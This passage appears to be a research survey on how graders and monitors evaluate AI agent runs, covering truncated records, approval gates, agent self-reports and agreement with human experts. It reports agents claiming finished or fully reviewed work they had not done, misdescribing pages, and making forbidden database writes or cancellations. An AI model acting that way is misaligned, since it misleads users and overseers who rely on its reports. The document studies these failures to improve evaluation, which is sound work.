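One retail customer wanted to cancel a garden hose but keep the rest of the order. The agent wrongly believed that it could cancel a single item, and cancelled the whole order. Software that looks for error messages would miss this mistake, because the tool carried out the agent's instruction. The grader found it because LiteTrajEval keeps the sequence of steps and the input to each one. The record still showed a request to cancel one item followed by a call to cancel the order.

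### Keeping more detail near the step in question

In TrajDebug, the method Qi and colleagues propose, a language model writes three versions of every step, with limits of 3,000, 1,200 and 600 characters, without first guessing which steps are suspicious. The model is told to keep constraints and plans in all three versions, and to copy names, numbers, identifiers and error messages exactly. A second pass inspects the steps one at a time, using the fullest version of the current step and shorter versions of steps further back.

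For each possible error, the model must quote both the mistaken words and the words they conflict with, which may come from the task, an earlier step or the same step. Later stages group errors about the same thing, set aside those that the agent repaired or that had no effect, and choose the cause from the rest.

TrajDebug found the cause of a failure in a 49-step airline run. The customer had $200 to spend, and the agent offered to upgrade only the outbound flight to business class for another $152. Airline policy required the same cabin on every flight in a reservation. The agent tried to book the upgrade, and after a string of failed payments it passed the customer to a person. TrajDebug kept the policy and compared the offer with it. A rule that favoured error messages would have kept the failed payments, which were consequences of the offer.

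TrajDebug named the right step in 34.1% of runs, averaged over seven datasets, compared with 25.7% when Qi and colleagues asked the same model directly. To test the compression by itself, they replaced it with truncation at a fixed length, and average accuracy on the customer-service and coding runs fell from 38.6% to 17.6%. The model reached 30.1% on those runs with neither the compression nor the later stages, so the detailed inspection lowered accuracy when it had the wrong text to work on.

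This comparison covers two ways of shortening, and no condition gave TrajDebug's later stages the complete text of the run. TrajDebug also takes substantial compute, because the model has to compress and then inspect every step. It relies on the agent's mistake conflicting with something a model can quote. For 46% of the customer-service failures with an agreed category, the conflict was with something earlier in the run, such as a tool result. If the shortened version of that earlier step omits the relevant detail, the inspection will miss the conflict.

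### 2,160 runs scored four ways

All of these methods rely on the grader to use the evidence once it is easy to find. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tests whether graders do. Two GPT-4.1 models acted as agents on 90 τ²-bench tasks, 50 for an airline and 40 for a shop. Each agent attempted every task three times without safeguards and three times under each of three sets of safeguards, for a total of 2,160 runs.

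The main grader, GPT-4.1-mini, judged every run twice, and a split vote counted as a pass. It saw the first 600 characters of each tool result. If the whole transcript exceeded 12,000 characters, it saw only the beginning and the end. A second version of the grader also received the airline's or shop's policy. The other two evaluators were a simple rule and the benchmark's own scoring program, which has an answer key for each task.

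The main grader gave the same verdict both times on 98.2% of runs but agreed with the benchmark on only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the benchmark had failed, and failed only 17 that the benchmark had passed.

To find out which was right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 runs without seeing the evaluators' verdicts or the answer key. One question was whether the agent had been right to change the database or leave it alone. Their first answers agreed only moderately (kappa 0.477), and they settled the differences in a meeting. In 11 runs, they found that the agent made a forbidden write, meaning a change to the database when the correct response was to make none. In one, the agent cancelled a reservation although the policy didn't allow it.

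The main grader passed all 11. Im then gave it the full transcripts of the 120 runs, 57 of which had been too long for the original limit, and it still passed 10. The version with the policy passed all 11 both times. The main grader's agreement with the human labels on whether the agent had handled the task correctly was 58.4% with the shortened transcripts and 60.4% with the full ones, a difference well within the margin of error.

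This grader did as well with the shortened record as with the full one, but only because it made so little use of either. The table shows that stronger models did better on the same full transcripts. It lists how many of the 11 forbidden writes each evaluator passed, and how many runs it failed among the 53 with any wrong decision about writing and among the 55 that were fully correct.

| Evaluator | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Wrong write decisions caught (of 53) | Correct runs failed (of 55) |
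|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| Benchmark scoring | 0 | 40 | 9 |

The policy made GPT-5.6 Sol stricter but no better at telling wrong decisions from correct ones. It caught every forbidden write but also failed 40 of the 55 correct runs. The share of wrong decisions it caught, minus the share of correct runs it failed, dropped from 44 to about 23 percentage points. Im chose the 120 runs partly because the evaluators disagreed on them, so these shares don't apply to all 2,160 runs.

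The simple rule uses no language model. It compares whether the answer key for the task includes a write with whether the agent made one. Its perfect score on forbidden writes was guaranteed, because Im counted a run among the 11 only if it contained a write that the answer key didn't expect, and the rule flags every such run.

The other columns are a fairer test. The rule caught 24 of the 53 wrong decisions, far more than either GPT-4.1 model, and failed only 2 correct runs. Its agreement with the human labels on task correctness was 76.6%, compared with 73.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy, which is not a significant difference. In 25 of the 29 cases the rule missed, the agent made an expected write with the wrong content or at the wrong time. The rule would have passed the tablet refund to the Mastercard, because the customer was entitled to a refund.

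Companies have no answer key for real customers' requests. Im suggests specifying for each type of request whether it should lead to a write. That would work for requests that only ask for information. But whether a cancellation should go through depends on the fare and the timing, so somebody still has to judge each case.

Simple rules can also be too strict. After his experiment, Mohammadi wrote a rule that required tool calls in a fixed sequence. It caught all 50 runs in which the agent had looked up the order a second time instead of looking up the policy, and it flagged none of the scripted correct runs. But it also flagged 27 of the 47 real-agent runs that his other rules had passed.

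### An approval gate that lost two facts

Im's safeguards included an approval gate that used GPT-4.1-mini to check each proposed write against the policy before it reached the database. Under the strictest set of safeguards, the agent could revise a rejected write, but if the gate kept rejecting it, the system blocked the write and ended the run.

Without safeguards, agents made forbidden writes in 60 of 540 runs, all but two of them for the airline. The strictest set of safeguards didn't significantly reduce this number. For GPT-4.1 in the shop, it may have done harm. Adding it changed the choice about whether to write from right to wrong in 17 runs and from wrong to right in only 4, though this difference wasn't significant either once I corrected for the number of tests.

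The gate used a digest of the conversation's 20 latest messages, each cut to its first 800 characters. If the total passed 6,000 characters, the digest kept only the 8 latest messages. Twenty messages reach that limit at an average of 300 characters each, and the shop's tool results averaged 976.

Im traced two runs in which the gate rejected valid requests. In the first, the agent wanted to change an order whose status was "pending", but the status appeared at character 950 of a tool result, after the cutoff. The gate repeatedly found nothing in the conversation to confirm the status, and after five rejections the system blocked the change. In the second, the customer had proved their identity early, but long tool results shrank the digest to 8 messages, which left out the identity check. The gate rejected a cancellation and a return three times, twice because it found no proof of identity,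 and the agent gave up. The main grader passed both runs, though neither customer got what they asked for.

The digest selected text by position, and both missing facts would have fitted in a few dozen characters. Im didn't repair the digest and rerun the experiment, so the digest is a confirmed cause in these two runs but only a possible cause of the wider pattern in the shop.

### Want of evidence and failure to use it

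The gate and the grader ran on the same model but failed for different reasons. The gate rejected the order change because its digest didn't contain the status, which a fuller record or a better selection would fix. The grader passed a forbidden cancellation even though it had the full transcript and the policy. It failed to use the evidence it had, so more text wouldn't have helped.

A developer can tell whether the record or the grader caused a wrong verdict by changing one thing at a time. If the same grader corrects its verdict once the missing material is restored, the record caused the error. If it doesn't, the developer can then keep the full record and change the instructions or the model. New instructions helped Mohammadi's grader once it had every step.

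A grader that ignores the evidence can make even a poor selection look safe. A fair test of a selection method therefore needs a grader that can already tell faulty runs from sound ones using the full record. Im ran the stronger models only on full transcripts, so we don't know how much worse GPT-5.6 Sol would have graded with the original cuts.

People can also check directly whether a record is sufficient. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents modify web applications, uses a grader that tries out the result in a browser. Annotators re-scored 300 of these tests using the screenshots and recorded actions. That record was enough for them to decide 261 cases, and the grader's score matched theirs in 95.0% of these. They had to open the application themselves for the other 39, where the match rate was only 38.5%. All the grader's navigation errors that the annotators found were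 among those 39, so some of the records were incomplete because the grader had navigated the application incorrectly.

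## Reports and summaries written by the agent itself

The digest in Im's approval gate cut every message at the same length, however well the agent had worked. But when the agent writes the record, what it leaves out depends on what it noticed, believed and thought mattered, so its omissions are correlated with its faults. For example, an agent that overlooks an error message carries on as if the step had worked, and leaves the error out of its report because it never noticed it.

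### When the agent overlooks an error

Suppose an agent issues several refunds in each of 100 runs. In 25 of the runs, the payment system rejects one refund and returns an error message. The agent notices the message in 15 of these runs and repeats the refund successfully. In the other 10, which are the faulty runs, it overlooks the message and a customer never gets the money.

A grader flags any run whose record shows a rejected refund and no successful second attempt. The software in the table keeps a random 15 of the 25 errors, each with what the agent did next, and removes the rest without marking the omission.

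| Record | Errors included | Faulty runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 25 of 25 | 10 of 10 |
| Record shortened by software | 15 of 25 | 6 of 10 on average |
| Agent's report | 15 of 25 | 0 of 10 |

The software and the agent leave out the same number of errors, but the agent reports only those it noticed and fixed. A stricter grader that flagged every mention of an error would flag 15 sound runs and still miss all the faulty ones. Even an ideal reader who knew the agent's habits would learn little, because 10 of the 85 runs with no reported error are faulty. That is about 12%, compared with 10% of all 100 runs.

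Real agents also report some errors that they couldn't fix, so their reports are usually more useful than this.

### Incomplete reviews

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often agents disclose unfinished work. They asked agents built on 12 models to review every file in a collection, such as a set of mathematical proofs or the code of a billing service, and to report the scope of their review. Each of the five collections contained one to four planted defects. Software counted a file as touched if the agent had seen at least one line that appeared in no other file.

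Even by that lenient measure, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. A grader then compared each report with the software's list of touched files. The agent claimed a complete review in 52.8% of the incomplete runs and didn't mention the untouched files in another 27.5%.

Agents reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time when they hadn't. The table shows how many defects they missed, counting each defect once for every run in which an agent could have found it.

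| Coverage and what the agent reported | Defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Left a gap and admitted it | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |
| Left a gap and didn't mention it | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Left a gap and claimed a complete review | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |

Only 22% of the missed defects were in runs where the agent had admitted a gap. A developer who repeated only those reviews could not have found the other 78%.

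Smyth and colleagues designed the collections to demand thorough reading, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. The rates will therefore not apply to every task. In a further experiment with six of the models, agents more often touched every file when they were required to delegate parts of the review to sub-agents. But when the review was still incomplete, they failed to disclose this in 83% to 100% of runs, depending on the model.

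### False claims of completion

An agent can also report that a task is finished when it isn't. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 real coding sessions, describes a developer who asked an agent to check item by item that a feature was complete and working. The agent replied that all 10 tasks were in place. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and got an error, because the database had no column for it.

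Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, looked for false claims of success in 1,730 failed runs on τ²-bench. Agents claimed success in 45% to 48% of the failed airline and retail runs, but in only 3% of the failed telecom runs. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also check the state of the system, which may discourage false claims, but one domain is not enough to establish the cause.

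Advani then asked five models whether the agent had completed the task in each of about 200 runs. Roughly half the runs were successes and half were false claims of success. The table gives the AUROC, which here is the probability that a grader rates a randomly chosen false claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen success. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Grader | Full run | Without the closing message | Customer's requests and tool results only |
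|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 |

Four of the five graders did slightly better without the agent's closing message. With about 100 runs in each group, most of these differences could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the message helped. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 0.632 even when it also had the benchmark's full task specification, so missing information was not the main problem. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer graders may do better.

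Advani concludes that graders treat confident language as evidence of success, based on a comparison between false claims of success and failures that the agent had admitted. A perfect grader would mark both as incomplete and score 0.5, but these graders scored between 0.18 and 0.30, which means they were much more likely to mark the admitted failures as incomplete. Some of this difference is reasonable because an admission is good evidence of failure, but graders should not treat the absence of an admission as evidence of success.

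The test on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps, also contained only false claims and admitted failures. The paper counts the graders' AUROC of at most 0.54 as a failure, but a perfect grader would again have scored 0.5, so the result doesn't show whether these graders could recognise a false claim.

### Rubrics learned from known outcomes

A grader over-credits an agent when it passes a failed run because the agent described the run well. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this by deriving the rubric from runs with known outcomes.

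The RubricForge method starts with a generic rubric, which a grader applies to a few runs. A model then reads the runs that the grader misjudged, along with the correct outcomes, and rewrites the rubric to describe visible signs of success or failure. After about 200 gradings, RubricForge selects the version whose grades best match the outcomes of a separate set of runs. The grader then applies this rubric to new tasks without knowing their outcomes.

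For customer-service runs from τ-bench, the final rubric asked whether the agent had:

- authenticated the customer
- verified the order
- carried out the request with the customer's explicit confirmation
- used its tools without errors
- communicated clearly

Among 52 failed test runs, the grader passed 9 with the generic rubric and 6 with the new one. The paper describes this as a reduction of roughly half, but it is a third. In one of the three runs that passed only with the generic rubric, the agent reported savings from flight downgrades it had never made. In another, it assured the customer that a certificate was available immediately, although it had never verified the order. In the third, the booking tool returned "payment amount does not add up" and the agent reported a successful booking. The new rubric could help there only because the grader saw the tool's response.

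The grader was still poor. The detection rate rose from 83% to 88%, but with either rubric the grader failed 8 of the 10 successful test runs, a false-alarm rate of 80%. The improvement in overall agreement was not statistically significant. On a shopping benchmark, the number of failures the grader wrongly passed fell only from 23 to 22 out of 47. One small model, Qwen2.5 7B, was both agent and grader throughout, so these results may not apply to stronger graders.

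### Support and correctness

Checking an agent's statements against the log doesn't catch every error, because a statement can have support in the log and still be wrong. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) tested support and correctness separately in compaction summaries from AppWorld runs, with GPT-5.6 Luna as both the agent and the summariser.

The researchers drew 300 entries from the summaries' sections on decisions and open tasks, and had LLM annotators label whether each entry was supported and whether it was correct. An entry counted as supported if a tool result or the previous summary established it, and as correct if following it would not violate any of the benchmark's checks. Two rounds of labelling agreed on at least 98% of the entries, and the researchers resolved the 10 disagreements.

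Two models then judged the same entries using only the information available when the summary was written. Jev, which returns a probability instead of text, had an AUROC of 0.905 for support and 0.733 for correctness. GPT-5.6 Luna had 0.792 for support and 0.639 for correctness. Both models judged support better than correctness, but the margins of error overlap because only 24 entries were incorrect.

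When Jev accepted every entry with a probability of at least 0.5, 96.9% of the accepted entries were supported, but it accepted only 64.2% of all the supported entries. The published rates imply that accepting everything would have been right about 82% of the time. They also imply that nearly two-thirds of the entries Jev rejected were supported, so a developer who deleted them all would lose a lot of sound information.

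Supported entries were also only slightly more likely to be correct than unsupported ones (92.2% versus 90.6%). An unsupported entry may be a sensible plan that no tool result could confirm, and a supported one may draw the wrong conclusion from a real result.

The previous summary also counts as a source of support, so a mistaken entry in one summary can support the same mistake in the next. Across all 667 summaries, the share of entries that Jev marked as unsupported fell from 29.2% in the first summary of a run to 12.6% in the third and later ones. Min and Chen attribute this decline to earlier summaries becoming sources for later ones, so it doesn't show that the later summaries were more accurate.

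Evidence can also be genuine but concern the wrong thing, as Yang, He and colleagues (2026) show in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. In one real coding session, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The service had passed its health check but was still running the old version. In another, an agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes to a different branch from the one the developer needed, and reported "Done". Yang and colleagues sampled 435 work reports and found that 37.24% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the agent's records established.

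Even a strong grader with the log can miss such claims, much as Mohammadi's grader missed invented promises. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and the logs of the work, and asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It flagged 59.7% of them. When the same model checked each claim against the log, guided by a list of common kinds of misreporting, it flagged 87.0%, and a larger share of its flags were right. The same researchers wrote the list and labelled the reports, which may have favoured the guided version.

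### When the summary changes the task

An agent that misunderstands a request may write the misunderstanding into its summary. In one run studied by Min and Chen, a user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The log had a yes or no for each habit, so the agent should have changed the meditation entry to "no". The summary instead recorded a decision to omit meditation, and the agent deleted the line. A grader with only the summary would think the agent had done what it was supposed to do.

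In 29 of 35 failed runs, the action that caused the failure carried out a specific entry in a summary. Tool results supported 4 of these entries, contradicted 3, and provided no support for the other 22. These proportions are rough because the failures came from just 10 groups of similar tasks, but they are a good reason to give the grader the user's original request even when the rest of the record is a summary.

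### Intentions and doubts

A developer who discarded all agents' reports would lose information that an action log lacks. In the tablet refund, a grader that saw only the action list would count two refunds, but one sentence from the agent about the blocked return would prevent that error.

Admissions of failure seem particularly reliable. *AgentSWE* (2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other agents, then compared their final reports with the records of the work. The records contradicted nine of the reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. Similarly, in the review experiment by Smyth and colleagues, the agents that admitted a gap had missed the largest share of the planted defects.

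A grader can therefore accept most admissions of gaps without checking them and focus on checking claims of success. But if developers train agents on the resulting scores, agents may learn that admitting a gap lowers their scores. Smyth and colleagues suggest that this kind of pressure may help explain false claims of completion, though they didn't test it.

An agent's reasoning text, where the log includes it, can also contain doubts and intentions. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trained classifiers to predict whether runs by one Qwen model had succeeded. Classifiers given only the reasoning reached an AUROC of 0.886, while those given the actions and tool results reached about 0.91, with or without the reasoning. Reasoning may therefore be a fair substitute when the rest of the log is missing, at least for a classifier trained on known outcomes.

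An LLM grader without that training may take the reasoning at face value. In the τ²-bench runs that Advani studied, another Qwen model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, falsely claimed success in 79% of its failures, the highest rate of the eight models. In those runs, it tended to reason that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that changing the reasoning text can sway graders even when the actions and their results stay the same.

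## How closely graders agree with human experts

Most of the experiments so far used a program or an answer key to identify faulty runs. Ordinary runs have neither, so evaluators usually have people label a sample. How well a grader agrees with these people depends on what the people saw, what the grader saw and what question they answered, and the main studies differ on all three.

### Web agents

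Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 runs by four agents on five web benchmarks. Six experts who research web agents labelled the runs. They saw every screenshot, action and piece of reasoning, and could open the website if the screenshots weren't enough. A second expert relabelled one agent's runs on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of ordinary websites, and agreed with the first expert on whether the agent had succeeded in 89.3% of them.

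The graders received much less information. Most of the 12 received the agent's actions and reasoning but only the last page, as a screenshot or a text outline of its elements. GPT-4o with the text outline had the highest precision, 69.8%, meaning that experts agreed with about 70% of its passes. The grader that used another model's descriptions of page changes had the lowest, 52.5%.

Precision alone doesn't show how many faulty runs a grader catches. For three of the benchmarks, the published success rates and precision figures are enough to work out the GPT-4o grader's errors.

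| Benchmark | Runs | Successful, according to experts | Precision | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 310 | 119 | 70% | 76% | 11% | 0.62 |
| VisualWebArena (tasks that depend on images) | 276 | 79 | 63% | 80% | 14% | 0.59 |
| WorkArena++ (office software) | 348 | 52 | 63% | 94% | 44% | 0.53 |

The grader had the same precision on the last two benchmarks, but it rejected 14% of the sound runs on one and 44% on the other. For comparison, the 89.3% agreement between two experts on WebArena corresponds to a kappa of about 0.78.

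The grader's errors also changed which agent looked better. According to the experts, an agent built on GPT-4o succeeded in 42.3% of its WebArena runs and one built on Qwen2.5-VL in 33.3%. The grader put them at 50.0% and 52.6%. It also reversed the two agents' ranking on WorkArena++, but not on VisualWebArena.

One of the paper's examples suggests a reason. A user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The Qwen agent opened the second product in the first row, but wrote in its reasoning that it had found the right one. The grader had no screenshots and accepted the agent's claim. A grader that relies on agents' own accounts will favour agents that misdescribe the page more often.

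Other errors had little to do with missing evidence. One agent was supposed to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box, but it stopped after putting the cereal in the cart. The grader wrote that the agent had bought it, although the list of actions contained no purchase.

Lù and colleagues also tested a smaller grader, GPT-4o mini, with different versions of the last page. Its precision on success was 60.7% without the page, 61.5% with the text outline, 64.5% with the screenshot and 62.1% with both. The last page therefore raised precision by at most 3.8 points, and providing both versions was less effective than providing the screenshot alone.

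The grader was worse at detecting useless repetition when it had the screenshot. It found 59.1% of the repetitive runs without the last page but only 18.5% with the screenshot. The list of actions already shows repetition, so the grader didn't need the image, which may have distracted it. The grader's precision on side effects never rose above 7.2%, so even at best about 13 of every 14 flags were wrong.

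### Phone agents

In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked a similarly general question, whether the agent completed the task, about 931 runs by phone agents. Nine graduate students labelled the runs, with two to four students on each. They could play a run back as a video and inspect its screenshots, actions and reasoning step by step. Pairs of students agreed on 88.4% of runs and settled the rest by discussion. The final labels were 492 successes and 439 failures.

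The researchers tested six grader designs, each with five models. Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. Because the labels were about evenly divided, the top figure corresponds to a kappa of about 0.82.

The lowest figure came from GPT-5-mini when it was given only the last screenshot and a list of the elements on it. The same model reached 90.8% when given the list of actions and 48 screenshots taken at regular intervals from the run. The two designs also used different prompts, so the difference in records may not explain the whole gap.

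A more controlled test changed only the screenshots. The setups in the middle three rows of the table cost about the same to run, because the grader got either a few large images or many small ones.

| What the grader saw besides the actions | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 screenshots, original resolution | 87.1% | 83.8% |
| 16 screenshots, 1/4 resolution | 91.2% | 86.5% |
| 48 screenshots, 1/16 resolution | 90.6% | 85.6% |
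| 192 screenshots, 1/64 resolution | 86.6% | 82.3% |
| 3 screenshots, original resolution, with the agent's reasoning | 88.8% | 83.8% |

Increasing the number of screenshots from 3 to 16 raised agreement by 3 or 4 percentage points. Increasing it to 192 eliminated that gain, probably because the images were too small to read. A developer with a fixed budget therefore does better with a moderate number of legible pages than with tiny images of every page.

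The best grader agreed with the final labels more often than pairs of annotators agreed with each other, but this doesn't show that it is better than a person. The annotators decided the final labels together, so one annotator's first verdict would also match those labels more often than it matched another annotator's first verdict.

Wang and colleagues then checked whether accurate graders also rank agents correctly. For each of the 30 combinations of grader design and model, they compared the agents' success rates according to the grader with the rates based on human labels. Graders with a higher F1 score ranked the agents more accurately (rank correlation 0.90), but precision was uncorrelated with ranking accuracy (0.00). Lù and colleagues had chosen precision as their main measure because they were thinking of selecting successful runs for training, where passing a failed run does the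 most damage. A developer who wants to compare agents needs a grader that also recognises successful runs.

### Long computer-use runs

In the web and phone studies, people usually saw more of the run than the grader did. *OSWORLD-PRO* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave both people and the grader the whole run and asked for much finer judgements. Its 305 desktop tasks are divided into an average of 9.2 subgoals each, which the agent has to complete in order. For every step, annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress towards it, and whether the step completed it. Each task took a person between 5 and 20 hours.

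A reviewer first labelled each run independently, which gives a measure of human agreement. The graders received all the screenshots of a run, sometimes hundreds, in a single request. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could process requests of that size.

The table gives the results for the largest of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting. F1 here is the average of the scores for "yes" and "no" answers. An answer counted only if the grader had answered the preceding question correctly.

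| Question about each step | Kappa between two people | F1, people | F1, GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent working on? | 0.987 | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 0.847 | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 0.869 | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 0.940 | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The grader nearly matched people at judging completion but did much worse at judging feasibility and progress. It was given the whole run, so missing evidence from the run cannot explain the difference.

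Feasibility is hard to judge partly because it can depend on something being absent. If a subgoal requires a menu option that doesn't exist, no single screenshot proves this, and the grader has to consider everything the agent opened. People marked 15.3% of the cases as infeasible, while the grader marked 5.1%. With reasoning turned off, the same model marked 9.7%, so reasoning made it less likely to mark a case infeasible and moved it further from the human labels.

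Wang and colleagues suspect that feasibility and progress are more subjective than completion. Their example is a step that adds a feature to a program but also introduces a bug, which a judge could reasonably call progress or not. Subjectivity can explain only part of the gap, because two people working separately agreed on these questions far more often than the grader agreed with people.

The grader did well at measuring how much of a task an agent finished. It correctly judged whether a subgoal was complete 94.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for people. Grading the benchmark at this setting cost about $250, while the human labels took more than 5,000 hours.

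### Grading notes and rubric items

Two studies with very high agreement broke the verdict into statements that a grader could check separately. *TALK, EVALUATE, DIAGNOSE* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) calls these statements grading notes. Each names one thing the agent should have done, such as "Agent should enable Wifi" or "Agent should cancel reservation K1NW8N". GPT-4.1 graded each note several times, and the majority verdict counted. The grader had the conversation and the tool calls but no access to the database.

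Human annotators then labelled a sample of notes as success, failure or ambiguous. The table gives kappa for runs by four agents on τ²-bench's airline tasks and on ToolSandbox, a benchmark of phone-assistant tasks. The number of notes is in brackets.

| Model behind the agent | τ²-bench airline | ToolSandbox |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.84 (42) | 0.92 (31) |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.71 (37) | 0.60 (40) |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 (27) | 0.80 (32) |
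| GPT-4o mini | 0.93 (30) | 0.94 (35) |

Kappa ranges from 0.60 to 0.94 across the four agents. Chong and colleagues highlight a range of 0.84 to 0.92 in their discussion, but it covers only the GPT-5 agent. Each figure comes from only nine or ten runs, and they counted every "ambiguous" label as agreement with the grader, which raises the scores.

With samples this small, one verdict can change kappa a lot. Suppose an agent satisfied 36 of 40 notes. A grader that missed one of the four failures and made no other mistake would have a kappa of 0.84. If it missed two, kappa would drop to 0.64. The low figures for the GPT-4.1 agent could therefore be due to chance, or to leniency, since the model was grading its own work.

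*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng et al., 2026) tested phone agents on requests that leave out details, such as "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The agent has to work out the restaurant from the user's history and ask for the time and the number of people. A rubric lists separate items for the booking and for each of these details. The grader, Claude Sonnet 5, received the screenshots, the actions and the final answer, along with the user's profile and the details the agent was supposed to ask for, so it had the correct restaurant, time and party size.

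On 100 runs, the grader agreed with human labels on 95.7% of rubric items (kappa 0.89) and 97.0% of whole-run verdicts (kappa 0.94), where a run passed only if it satisfied every item. The second figure is surprisingly high because tasks averaged about five items, and if disagreements were spread at random, the grader and the annotators would have agreed on all five in only about 80% of runs.

This could be because several disagreements fell in the same run. It could also be because a disagreement on one item doesn't change the overall verdict if the agent clearly failed another. Such failures were common, since even the best agent succeeded on only 47.7% of tasks.

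### How much checkable criteria contribute

The rubrics may not explain the whole difference between a kappa of about 0.6 for web runs and about 0.9 in these two studies, because the studies also used different models, tasks and records. The phone study had no task-specific rubric, and its best grader still reached about 0.82.

That study also tested an adapted version of the design by Lù and colleagues, which gave the grader the last screenshot, a list of the elements on it and a summary of the steps. Gemini 3 Flash graded 89.3% of phone runs correctly with this design, for a kappa of about 0.79. The original design with GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.62 on WebArena. The tasks also differed, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the newer model, but a good part of it came without checkable criteria.

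OSWorld-Pro gives better evidence that agreement depends on what the grader is asked, because the model and the record stayed the same. The grader nearly matched people in judging whether a step completed a subgoal, which it can often confirm from one screen. It did less well on progress and feasibility, which require it to weigh the step against the rest of the run. The models in the Rwanda study had a similar weakness in judging demographic bias.

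The grader in iPrefBench also had the correct answers, which *No Free Labels* found can greatly improve a grader's agreement with experts. Nobody has separated this benefit from that of dividing the verdict into items. Doing so would require testing the same grader on the same runs with and without each.

Specific items also narrow what agreement measures. In the restaurant example, suppose the agent books the right table but cancels another reservation by mistake. If the rubric covers only the restaurant, time and party size, a grader and a human can agree on every item and both pass the run. Grading notes have the same limit. Chong and colleagues acknowledge another limit, which is that their grader can't detect a failed database change if the log contains no sign of the failure.

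### When experts see only what the grader sees

*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared its grader with three human experts on a benchmark for agents that act on images, for example by adding an event to a calendar from a photo of a poster. Each expert labelled the same 100 runs without seeing the grader's verdicts. The experts received exactly the information the grader had, including its instructions, the criteria for completing the task and a list of changes to the database, so that any disagreement would come from judgement and not from unequal information.

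Pairs of experts agreed on 89.3% of runs, with a mean kappa of 0.782. The table compares four graders with the experts' majority verdict, which was a pass for 44 runs and a fail for 56.

| Grader | Kappa | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 0.741 | 82% | 7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.709 | 96% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0.677 | 84% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.578 | 96% | 41% |

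Ma and colleagues chose Claude as their main grader because it rarely passed a failed run. But it also rejected 12 of the 44 runs the experts had passed, so the benchmark understates how often agents succeed. Repeating the grading wouldn't reveal this bias, because the overall success rate moved by less than two percentage points when Claude graded the same runs three times.

The choice of grader had little effect on the agents' ranking but a larger effect on their scores. The top agent, Claude 4.5 Opus, had a success rate of 48.8% with Claude as the grader and 58.5% with Qwen. Qwen also seemed to favour agents from its own family. Its scores were 6.8 points higher than Gemini's for Qwen agents but only 1.3 points higher for other agents.

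Claude's kappa of 0.709 measures its agreement with the experts' majority verdict, whereas the human ceiling of 0.782 measures agreement between individual experts. The paper describes the two figures as close, but they are not directly comparable. The published agreement rates imply that the experts split two to one on 16 of the 100 runs, so the average expert matched the majority on about 95% of runs, compared with 86% for Claude. The experts' figure is inflated because each expert's vote helped form the majority, but the true gap is probably still wider than the kappas suggest.

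Giving the grader and the human experts the same record is a good way to measure the grader's judging skill. It can't reveal what the record leaves out, because the experts don't see it either. This mattered little in MM-ToolSandBox, where the record included the whole conversation, the tool results, the images and the database changes, but the same design could be badly misleading with a short record.

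In the earlier example of 100 refunds, the agent skipped the eligibility check 20 times without leaving a trace in the reply. If its only error in 10 other runs was omitting the refund amount that the rubric requires in the reply, experts and a grader who see only the replies will flag the same 10 runs and agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1. Experts with the full transcript would flag 30 runs. Measured against their labels, the grader's detection rate is 33% and its kappa is 0.41.

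To test whether a short record supports valid grades, an evaluator should therefore give the grader only that record, but take the reference labels from experts who have the full transcript and the final state of the environment.

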